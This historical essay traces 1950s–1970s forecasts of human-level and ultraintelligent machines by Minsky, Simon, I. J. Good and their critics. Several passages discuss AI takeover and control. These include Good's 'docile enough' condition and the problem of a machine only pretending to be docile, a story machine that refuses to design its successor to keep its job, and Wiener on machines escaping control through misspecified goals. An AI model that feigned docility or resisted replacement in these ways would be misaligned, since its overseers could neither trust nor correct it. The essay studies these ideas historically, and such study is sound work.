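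By 1964 Minsky was predicting, according to Burck, that computers would in many ways be smarter than people in thirty years, or by about 1994. He expected something that could hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard, but added that "if we loaf, we may never have it". Making the date depend on effort is sensible, but it also makes the forecast hard to refute, since anyone can say after a failure that researchers should have worked harder.

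### The passage of September 1966

Arthur C. Clarke brought one of Minsky's most striking statements to many readers when he quoted it in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968). He credited Minsky but did not name the source, which was the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*. The magazine reprinted part of the original fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Clarke's extract and the reprint end with the same sentence, but each includes parts of the argument that the other omits.

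Minsky argued that a program could not make itself much better unless it had at least a basic understanding of how it solved problems and could recognize when a change had helped. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this. If it had a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. He thought the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He predicted that "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin once people had written programs that could really improve themselves.

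In the passage that Clarke quoted, Minsky called it unreasonable to expect machines to stop improving once they were "nearly as intelligent as we are", or people to keep up with them for ever. He left open whether people could keep control of the machines, and whether they would want to. Either way, he wrote, the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change what people did and hoped for.

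This is a forecast of machines smarter than people, and it rests on the same mechanism as Good's intelligence explosion. It has no date, and Minsky said it was hard to tell how close the threshold was. The argument that machines would not stop at the human level is fairly strong, since nothing about a self-improving program would make it stop there. He had less support for the idea that the process would be rapid. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and a program that can improve simpler programs could be far from able to improve itself. The words "not quite" suggest Minsky thought the distance was short, but neither extract includes an estimate of it.

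### "Within a generation"

In 1967 Minsky published *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, a book on the mathematical theory of computers. On its second page he described the mechanization of intellectual processes as a new technological revolution. He wrote that it had begun with machines that played games and learned to play them, and machines that handled abstract mathematics and expressions in ordinary language. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

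Mitchell quotes this forecast without the part about compartments, which is Minsky's only explanation of "substantially solved". That part shows that he expected machines to manage most kinds of intellectual work but allowed for exceptions. He did not say that they would do this work better than people. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast date falls between 1992 and 1997, close to the date he had given in 1964. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a much shorter forecast to him, of three to eight years, but he denied having made it.

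None of these statements gave a particular year for a machine that would surpass people at everything.

| Forecast | Date implied | Equal to people or beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | Beyond, at one game |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important theorem, music of value | 1967 | Equal to skilled people, at one task each |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: same range of problems as the human mind | None | Equal, in range |
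| Simon, 1960: any work that a person can do | 1980 | Equal, job by job |
| Minsky, 1961: may surpass people in general intelligence | Within "our lifetime" | Beyond |
| Minsky, 1964: smarter than people in many ways | About 1994 | Beyond, in many ways |
| Minsky, 1966: will not stop near the human level | None | Beyond |
| Minsky, 1967: few compartments of intellect left out | About 1992 to 1997 | Equal, in most fields |

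### Why they were confident

Simon said that he based his ten-year predictions on the existing programs and the speed of research. In a passage quoted by Myers in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, he and Newell wrote that the research of "the past three years" was about to extend the use of computers to judgment and intuition. The Logic Theory program had indeed gone from a specification on paper to a working theorem prover in well under two years. But three years of progress was a short record on which to base a ten-year forecast, and researchers had naturally begun with problems that looked manageable.

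Chess was a deliberate choice for the first prediction. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s saw playing great chess as the core of human intellect. They believed they could isolate the principles behind all intelligent behaviour as easily in chess as anywhere else, then apply those principles to other fields. On this view, a program that became world champion would bring its makers most of the way to a human-level machine.

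Feigenbaum and McCorduck pointed out that some brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else, and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Arthur Samuel told Burck that his checkers program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed allowed a detailed but unimaginative analysis, and he expected any future computer chess champion to win the same way. If a computer can win that way, its victory is weak evidence that it could run a hospital or write a good novel.

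The interest in chess rested on a belief that a few general principles explained all thinking. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, wanted a theory that would predict how well a person would do at a given task and explain which mental processes the person used. They tried to put such general principles into a program called the General Problem Solver, which reasoned about means and ends and broke large problems into smaller ones. A traveller with a flat tyre reasons in much this way. She needs the car to reach the airport and a sound tyre to use the car, so she deals with the tyre first. The method was appealing because nothing in it is specific to airports or cars.

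The best evidence Burck reported for this approach came from Geoffrey Clarkson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Clarkson studied how an investment officer at a trust chose shares, then wrote a program that followed the same steps. In several tests it predicted the officer's portfolios very accurately, down to the names of the companies and the number of shares. Simon concluded that the free behaviour of a reasonably intelligent person could be "the product of a complex but finite and determinate set of laws". But Clarkson had to work out the steps for this one job before he could write the program. Doing the same for every occupation would take a very long time, even if all the results fitted one general scheme.

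Newell and Simon also argued that people and computers are equally determinate, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterward. If this is right, it is a good reason to think a human-level machine is possible. It doesn't show when one will be built, because the fixed laws a system follows can take centuries to discover. According to a 1994 history that Muehlhauser quotes, most early researchers thought they would find out how people think within a matter of years.

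Minsky had less faith in a single set of principles. In the 1961 paper he estimated that a complete search of chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ choices of move, too many even for a computer made from every particle in the galaxy, so faster hardware alone would never be enough. He also examined hill-climbing, in which a program makes small changes and keeps those that help, much as Samuel's program adjusted its weights. He observed that on hard problems a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, which leaves the program with nothing to guide its search. He doubted that any one simple mechanism would produce an efficient general problem solver and expected an intelligent machine to need many, arranged in hierarchies. The date of such a machine would then depend on how many of these mechanisms researchers still had to invent, and Minsky did not give a number.

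## I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1970

I. J. Good estimated both when an ultraintelligent machine would be built and what it would cost. During the Second World War he was Alan Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The two men played chess and talked about intelligent machines there, according to the filmmaker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Turing concluded before Good did that machines would surpass people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as saying in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

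Good set out his forecast in four texts. The first was a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, which IBM published the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The second was a 1962 chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence. The third was *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which he had drafted by April 1963, and the fourth was a 1970 paper on the future social effects of computers.

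### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's best-known statement of the argument takes up only a few lines of the 1965 paper. Its steps are:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore far better than people at designing machines.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
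5. The new machine can do the same, and so can each one after it.
6. Machine intelligence therefore grows explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good assumes step 1, and his dates and costs are mostly about when people would get that far. Few people would dispute step 2, and step 3 follows from the first two.

Step 4 relies on an assumption Good did not state, that designs better than the first machine exist and that the machine can find them. Suppose a human team takes ten years to design the first machine, and the machine could have done the same job in one year. The machine is far better than the team at design, but it has not yet produced anything better than itself. The assumption is plausible for the first machine, because it would be a strange coincidence if people's first success were also the best possible design.

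It is much less obvious that the process would continue for long. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and each machine designs a successor that is 10% better. The 25th successor scores more than 1,000. But if the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the scores are 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, never reaching 120. Every machine in the second series designs a better one, as step 5 requires, but there is no intelligence explosion.

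Good's conclusion also depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the rest fit into the second year, but if each takes twice as long, the tenth takes 512 years. His conclusion therefore requires that the returns to design work not shrink too fast, and he gave no argument that they wouldn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, later called it an open problem how fast a machine's intelligence would grow if the machine reinvested it in improving itself.

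Design is also only part of making a machine. Somebody or something has to build and test each new design, and finishing the plans for a chip factory sooner doesn't speed up its construction. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, writes that self-improving programs have become practical, but that full self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

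Good's definition of an explosion was fairly modest, though. In a note to the 1962 chapter, he explained that "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Growth that eventually levels off could meet that definition, and it would still leave people far behind if it leveled off well above them.

Good assumed more than he needed to, because a machine that was good at designing machines could start an explosion even if it were hopeless at poetry or politics. The 1959 version of his argument required only a machine "good enough" to work on designing a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. After that, Good wrote, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer have to work.

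In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He thought intelligent people often overlooked this possibility.

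Good offered little evidence for this. He mentioned that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If they aren't, tripling the number of neurons is not enough, and the brain's organisation must matter a great deal.

### From a small lizard to a baby Newton

The 1962 chapter contains Good's fullest account of how people might reach the first step. Good reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms have existed for only about the last million. If the whole process took two billion years, the human part was one two-thousandth of it. He concluded that the main problem was to match the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts".

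Computers could already play draughts (checkers) by 1962, so Good evidently didn't think Samuel's draughts program was most of the way to a baby's intelligence. He wanted a machine with the general ability to learn that even a lizard has.

Good thought that people who had built a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence could probably build one with a baby's for many times the cost. By spending a small percentage more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

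The argument measures difficulty by how long evolution took, which is risky. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of that time went into traits such as digestion and immunity, which a machine doesn't need. The last million years may also have included some improbable change that engineers would find hard to copy. Still, the argument has some force because human brains are similar to those of other mammals, and it would be surprising if the step from a chimpanzee to a person required an entirely new design.

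There is another gap at the end of the argument, because it isn't clear why a machine with Newton's ability should improve on a design if people of the same ability have already done their best on it. Good's remarks elsewhere in the chapter suggest an answer. He expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons, and he thought that machines could communicate so closely that they acted as one, while human committees had to use slow speech. A machine no cleverer than Newton could therefore outdo human designers, since at a thousand times his speed it would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks.

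### How he arrived at the cost

In 1962 Good estimated that the machine would cost 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, and he called it cheap at the price. His central estimate was about $500 million, with a range of about $50 million to $5 billion.

He said he put the cost so high because the human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other neurons. His middle figure is equivalent to 5 cents per neuron, or a twentieth of a cent per dendrite. He did not say what an artificial neuron would cost, so his explanation accounts for a high estimate but not for this particular figure.

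Good also thought he might have overestimated. If a component is a million times as fast as a neuron, it can in principle do the work of a million neurons by simulating each in turn, so 10,000 components would be enough for the whole cortex. But the machine would also need a very large, very fast memory to store the state of every neuron and the strength of its connections to the others.

By 1965 Good was less hopeful about the cost of simulating a brain. He wrote that "say a hundred billion dollars" might pay to simulate all its neurons, at ten dollars each. Ten dollars is 200 times the cost per neuron implied by his middle figure of 1962.

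Good tried to estimate what such a machine would be worth. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes's work at no less than £100 billion to the world. Good called this amount a keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million keynes, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, spending that much would be worthwhile if the chance of success were one in a billion.

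The calculation is partly a joke, and nobody can price the survival of the species, but it shows how far the cost exceeded the likely budget. At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was $280 million, so simulating a brain at ten dollars a neuron would have cost about 360 times the money Good expected. He hoped that people working closely with computers would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants.

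### The four dates

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1½", or 13.3 to 30 years, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. Muehlhauser collected this and the later forecasts from the original texts.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979, within a range of 1972 to 1989 | 20 (13 to 30) |
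| 1962 | Machines that set off an explosive development in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, within a range of 1984 to 2004 | 24 (14 to 34) |

The range in Good's 1959 forecast applied only if people built the artificial brain within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on". He therefore allowed a substantial chance that it would take more than a century or never happen. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with his expectation that, if it did happen, it would take no more than thirty years.

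Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed his central date back by 16 years, or two years for each year that passed. The forecasts differ slightly in what they predict, but all seem to describe a machine at or near the start of an intelligence explosion. The 1965 paper partly explains the change. If the big grants were to arrive only after the successes of about 1980, then 1978 was already too early. Good kept his argument for an explosion as he revised the date, and each date passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

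### The machine Good had in mind

In the IBM lecture, Good distinguished two ways to build an intelligent machine. Engineers could analyse an intelligent activity and write a program to do it, as Samuel had done with checkers, or they could imitate the brain. He pointed out that people might be able to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. This was an important advantage if, as he believed, the hard part of designing a thinking machine was spelling out what people do unconsciously, such as recognising a friend's face, which most people can do but could not explain.

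Good didn't know how much of the brain an engineer would have to copy. He listed fifteen of its features, including the vast number of neurons and the effects of drugs, and called their relative importance "the 64-million dollar question".

Good found only limited encouragement in Rosenblatt's perceptron. He had heard that Rosenblatt told a recent conference that his new mathematical work replaced his earlier work and was also incorrect. As far as Good knew, nobody had yet properly reported the experimental results. Good was therefore interested in networks mainly because of facts about the brain.

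The most important of these was that the brain does many things at once. In 1965 Good put the cortex at about five billion neurons. A neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, so the cortex could in theory produce at most about five trillion firings a second. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. Even if a computer could handle one firing per pulse, it would be 5,000 times too slow, and since each neuron has thousands of connections, the real shortfall could be a factor of millions. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with vast numbers of components working at the same time.

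He was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and he thought the brain might do much of its work several times over to guard against errors. A machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

Wiring together billions of artificial neurons would obviously be difficult, so Good suggested giving many of them tiny radio transmitters and receivers with a very short range. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and a closer match would make the connection stronger. To reward the machine for a good answer, its trainer would improve the tuning of the connections that had produced it.

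Good thought the machine's wiring could be partly random at the start. In 1959 he argued that a large enough random network would contain every smaller network that anyone would ever need. Ashby had said much the same about random sequences, which would contain the right answers if they were long enough. In both cases, something has to pick out the useful part. Good proposed doing this by reinforcement. A teacher would strengthen whatever worked and weaken whatever didn't, much as adults teach a small child, and would use ordinary language once the machine could follow it.

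Good also wanted the machine to teach itself. If it could detect that it had found a better way of classifying its experiences, it could strengthen the successful procedure without a teacher. It might also learn to improve its method of improving procedures, which Good called learning of type II. He thought it would need some measure of simplicity, "even if it is nowhere near optimal", so that it would choose simple explanations over complicated ones.

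### Memory and meaning

Good thought that storing knowledge was the easy part, and wrote that the "near magic" of human memory lay in recall. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which over seventy years would mean almost 400 a day. At 100 binary digits each, the statements would take up a billion digits, the amount of storage Turing had named in 1950. They would fit on about 31 reels of the IBM 704's tape. The 704 would take about three hours to read all the reels, while a person usually finds a relevant memory in a second or two.

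His theory of meaning was an attempt to explain how the brain does this with so few resources. When people hear speech, they quickly replace the exact sound with a word, and later they often remember what a speaker meant but not the words. Each replacement leaves less to store and process, which in his theory is why people use meanings. Good called this replacement regeneration, by analogy with equipment that receives a distorted electrical pulse and sends on a clean one.

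Converting a sound into a word too early can lose information. Suppose a noisy word is 60% likely to be "cat" and 40% likely to be "bat". A machine that always picks the likelier word will write "cat" and lose the alternative. If it keeps both probabilities, it can use the rest of the sentence to decide. If the next words are "flew out of the cave", and these are a hundred times as likely after "bat" as after "cat", the probability of "bat" rises to about 98.5%. Good was sure that a machine would have to work with probabilities like this to understand normal speech. He thought it would be seriously difficult to estimate the probability of things that had never happened before, such as a sentence nobody had yet spoken.

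Good's subassembly theory was an account of how neurons could store meanings. It modified a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a concept corresponds to the activity of a large group of neurons, called a cell assembly. Good gave an important role to subassemblies, which are smaller groups within an assembly. He had suggested in 1959 that the brain probably uses the same neurons in a great many subassemblies.

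He compared this to a way of indexing documents with punched cards. Suppose each card has 100 places for holes. If every subject gets its own place, the cards can cover only 100 subjects. But a librarian can give each subject a random pattern of 13 places, and punch all the patterns that apply to a document on the same card. A card with five subjects will have holes in about half its places. Searching for a subject will sometimes turn up an irrelevant card, but there are about 7 million billion patterns of 13 places, so the librarian will not run out.

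A brain that worked like this could hold far more concepts than one that used a separate neuron for each. It would also survive damage well. Good noted that surgeons can sometimes remove part of a person's cortex with little noticeable effect, apart from some loss of general intelligence.

Good called the paper speculative and did not propose a design. He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

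### What has held up

Jeff Kaufman went back to Good's paper in November 2026 because he had only seen people cite one paragraph of it (jefftk, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, LessWrong, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was then estimating that an intelligence explosion would start in 2027, and Kaufman wanted to know what Good had expected six decades earlier. He spent a morning discussing the paper with Claude Fable 5.2, an AI model made by Anthropic, and left the most technical ideas to an appendix that the model wrote.

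That morning's work is some evidence in Good's favour. The model is a large artificial neural network that learned most of what it can do, and it could discuss a difficult paper in ordinary English. Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to have all these features, at a time when most of the impressive programs searched using rules their programmers had written. He was also right that the hardware would have to do many things at once. He wanted his network to have an ordinary computer "at its beck and call" and a large store of information to consult, and current models can run programs and search the web.

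Good's ideas about probability have also held up. Language models estimate how likely each possible next word is, even in sentences that nobody has written before. In a modern network, each artificial neuron usually helps represent many concepts, much as Good supposed, although engineers did not arrive at this through the subassembly theory.

Good was less successful in predicting how the machine would learn. Language models get most of their knowledge by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and reinforcement mainly comes later, which is very unlike how a child is brought up. Engineers also plan the wiring of a network and leave only the starting strengths of the connections to chance. The radio-linked neurons came to nothing. Processors reached a billion pulses a second around 2000, about twenty years later than he expected.

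In the 1962 chapter, Good reported a useful warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments with artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few components. The Mark I Perceptron, with its 512 association units, proved a poor guide to networks with billions of adjustable connections. But in 1962 nobody could tell whether making networks larger would improve them or just create new problems.

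### Good's doubts about a ceiling

Good admitted that machine intelligence might stop at a modest level. In that case, he wrote in 1962, people would have to be satisfied with "merely fantastically useful" machines that had an immense memory and only a little intelligence. They would transform scientific research and trade, and would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought any explosive progress would then have to come from specially bred human geniuses, who might also find a way to overcome the limit on machine intelligence.

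Good considered that intelligence might have a limit because a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, and why genius and madness seem to go together.

But Good preferred other explanations. He suggested that human heads may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy, and that neurons may be as small as they can be without becoming too noisy. Geniuses and mad people may have something in common because others often treated them badly when they were young. If human brains are limited by the size of head a body can support, that limit doesn't apply to a machine in a building. This is a good reason to doubt that machines can't exceed human intelligence, although it doesn't rule out a somewhat higher limit.

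An editor of the book added a different objection in brackets at the end of the chapter. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them, and that human scientists might sometimes have an advantage from drawing on experiences that no one can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one, because that field's lack of progress has a simpler explanation. But the general point is sound, since even an intelligent machine would have to wait for the results of a ten-year medical trial.

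### "Docile enough"

Good began the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Kaufman takes this to mean that Good feared people would otherwise kill themselves off. The paper supports that reading, since Good valued the machine so highly for improving humanity's chances of surviving.

He was not sure the outcome would be good. He wrote that the machine's value would be enormous but that "the sign is uncertain", and he mentioned that the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether a machine might feel pain, and whether it would be right to take an ultraintelligent machine apart once it was obsolete.

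In his most famous sentence on the subject, Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes that writers often leave out this condition, and that Good evidently did not expect people to work out how to control the machine themselves.

People would most need the machine's advice if it were not docile, but then they could not trust it. The idea makes more sense if the first machine is docile and the danger comes from its successors, because people could ask the first machine how to keep control of the later ones. They would still need a way to tell a docile machine from one pretending to be docile, and Good did not suggest any.

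Good considered a machine that put its own interests first. In one science-fiction story, a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. Good answered that people could let the machine improve itself, for instance by adding new equipment. This would remove its reason to refuse, but it would leave people with a selfish machine that was getting more powerful.

As a political safeguard, Good had proposed in 1962 that there should sooner or later be only one of these machines, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines could hold a summit meeting by satellite and would presumably decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government and added, "Oracles of the world unite!" He was at least partly joking, but the two parts of the plan fit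 together poorly, because it is doubtful that the United Nations, or anyone else, would control machines that could decide among themselves to merge.

In his 1970 paper, Good discussed whether people could simply switch off an ultraintelligent machine, and he proposed an association to study how such machines would affect society.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

Late in life Good seems to have become much more pessimistic, judging by a short autobiography he wrote in 1998, at age 82, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good's death in 2009, his former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes from it.

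Writing about himself in the third person, Good recalled the first sentence of the 1965 paper, which he had written during the Cold War, and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

The only source for this account is Barrat's report of an unpublished document, and he is not always careful with details. He places Rosenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead of Cornell, and he says IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, more than a year after Good had lectured on it at IBM. But there is no obvious reason to doubt that Good wrote the biography. Barrat quotes it directly and says how he got it, and Pendleton had told him about Good's change of mind before she found the document.

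In 2005 Virginia Tech, where Good had taught since 1967, reissued his paper with the original first sentence. This was only a reprint, so it doesn't show that he had changed his mind again.

Good wrote only that he "suspects" the word should change, which is weaker than a prediction of extinction. In the passage Barrat quotes, he does not withdraw the argument for an intelligence explosion. He had already worried in 1962 about rival machines in America and Russia, but he then expected the machines to end their rivalry by joining together.

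## How scientists and philosophers answered the forecasts, 1960 to 1972

Simon, Minsky and Good were unusual in publishing forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on artificial intelligence contained no forecast of when a machine would reach human level. Nobody seems to have worked out the exact share, but in a later collection of 65 forecasts by individuals, only five were made before 1971 by the field's first researchers. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more hopeful than it was.

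Several of the people who answered the forecasters thought the predicted dates were too early, and a few thought a digital computer could never be intelligent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener mainly feared what would happen if the machines worked.

### Pierce, McCarthy and Minsky in 1961

In 1961 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a series of lectures on management and the computer of the future. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, began his lecture by admitting that he was no expert on computers. He then described some things that existing programs did badly.

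John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, answered that Pierce was right about current uses of computers but that his general picture was "almost completely false". McCarthy called it static because Pierce had based it on the computers of 1961 and on practices that were in some cases already obsolete. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and replied point by point. Minsky then made his bets about what an IBM 704 could learn to read. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" He added that people like to talk about future events that nobody can prove will not happen, and that everyone could enjoy several futures until the only real one came.

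McCarthy's complaint was fair. Someone who judged space travel by Goddard's altitude record would have made the mistake McCarthy accused Pierce of making. But the complaint shows only that the programs of 1961 were weak evidence against the success of later ones. Pierce wanted to know whether to expect those later programs soon, and the complaint gives no reason to think so. Minsky's bet had no date, so he could not lose it.

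McCarthy's own lecture in the series was about time-sharing, and he was too optimistic about how soon it would spread. In time-sharing, many people at separate terminals use one computer, each as if they had it to themselves. Programmers at the time handed in a deck of punched cards and waited hours or days for the results. In *Old and New Models of the Computerized World of the Future*, McCarthy (1984) recalled that he had expected time-sharing to become the dominant way of using computers by 1965. Both experts who discussed his lecture agreed that time-sharing was feasible, and experimental systems were running a year later. But Stanford, where McCarthy had moved, did not switch its undergraduates to time-sharing until 1976, and most other universities switched later still. The systems needed more computing power than he had expected, and IBM left the necessary features out of most models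 of its new computer.

So McCarthy's forecast was off by more than ten years, even though experts agreed the project would work and he was helping to build it. A human-level machine depended on far more unsolved problems. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, McCarthy nevertheless founded Stanford's artificial intelligence project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

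### Shannon's doubts

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth organisers, described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore, a mathematician, had arranged computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled the brain. On the far right Moore put people who saw a computer as a glorified slide rule, and on the far left people who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. He had placed Shannon "a little left of center". Shannon thought Pierce's position was close to dead centre.

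Shannon said that many of the disagreements arose because people did not distinguish between the computers they used for everyday work, the experimental programs that learned, and the computers of later generations. This explains much of the argument between Pierce and McCarthy, since Pierce was talking about the programs of 1961 and McCarthy was talking about what would replace them.

Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, if the brain is a machine. But he noted that one machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another. If a computer needed an hour to imitate one second of a brain's activity, it would take almost ten years to imitate a day of thought. He added that someone would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do.

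He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job. He was almost certain that much smaller components would be available within a decade, but thought the design might be "very difficult for humans to invent".

In a 1963 article, Shannon predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He expected nothing very spectacular from artificial neural networks in that time, unless scientists made a breakthrough in understanding real neurons. He wrote that even if people had ten billion components, they would not know how to connect them to simulate a brain. He also considered what people would do if machines became smarter than they were and started to take over. Judging by the intelligence of existing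 machines and the difficulty of programming anything general, he thought people would not have to face that problem for a long time, if ever.

Shannon was right that it was a long way off. He qualified his own forecast by warning that predictions tend to be too conservative, because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially. His idea of functions spread over many components describes modern neural networks well, although they run on digital chips.

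### Licklider, Kelly and Selfridge, and Campaigne

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider avoided the argument about dates almost entirely. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he conceded that in the distant future machines alone would do the best thinking, but he expected a fairly long period before then in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work.

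Licklider cited an estimate by a study group on Air Force research that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His proposal was worth following either way, because the partnership would give people fifteen good years even if thinking machines came in 1980, and would be more valuable if they took five centuries.

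John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT disagreed about almost everything, according to Burck, but they wrote a paper together. They compared researchers to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had tested their axes on twigs and made boats of paper. In principle the pioneers could cut down any tree and cross any river, but some trees might be miles thick, and the continent might be two light-years across. The pioneers did not see "a river of molten lava", an obstacle that would make them admit at once that their tools were useless.

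The comparison was a fair account of the evidence in the early 1960s. Researchers knew of nothing that ruled out a thinking machine, and they had no idea how much work remained. Neither the comparison nor anything else they knew could help someone choose between a forecast of twenty years and one of two thousand.

In *Time Is*, a September 1964 talk printed by the US National Security Agency, Howard Campaigne took a middle position with more enthusiasm. He wanted researchers to start with the machine and find out what limited it, because psychologists understood human intelligence so poorly. He thought the history of flight supported him. People had dreamed for centuries of imitating birds, but they finally got into the air with the propeller and the internal combustion engine, which do not exist in nature and were developed by engineers more interested in engines than in birds.

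Like Minsky, Campaigne thought that faster computers alone would never be enough for chess, and he put more hope in better programs. He showed how much a program could gain from a good intermediate goal. Suppose a problem has six unknown numbers, each with 40 possible values. A blind search has to consider 40⁶, or about four billion, combinations. If the program can settle three of the numbers first and then the other three, it has to consider only 2 × 40³, or 128,000. But only some problems have such a goal. Campaigne also knew of no program that could do induction, which he called jumping to conclusions.

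He had read that a machine would soon be chess champion and called the idea "fatuous". He pointed out that a cyclist would win every Olympic footrace if the rules allowed bicycles. He was objecting to giving a machine the title, not disputing its ability, and Simon had already made an exception in 1957 for rules that barred computers. Campaigne agreed that a rule against mechanical aids would be a sign of progress. He thought that if people could build a thinking machine, self-respect required them to do it, just as it required them to put a man on the Moon.

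### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener, an MIT professor, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

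Wiener's main example was Samuel's checkers program, which could beat Samuel after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener concluded that the program had escaped from its maker's "completely effective control". He accepted that people might in principle understand everything a machine did. But a machine works much faster than people do, so they might understand what it was doing only after it had finished, when it was too late to stop it.

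The danger Wiener described required neither malice nor superhuman intelligence. If the owner of a bottle factory programmed it for maximum production, it might fill the warehouse with unsaleable bottles and bankrupt him before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to train on war games, because a real war would leave nobody to learn from it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants exactly what people ask for. He concluded that people should be quite sure they had given a machine the purpose they really wanted and not "a colorful imitation of it".

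He also thought that people wanted machines to be both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient. Slaveholders had wanted the same of slaves, and he thought the two aims were incompatible. Some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he made no prediction. He thought that the brain would long remain better than any machine at some level of thought.

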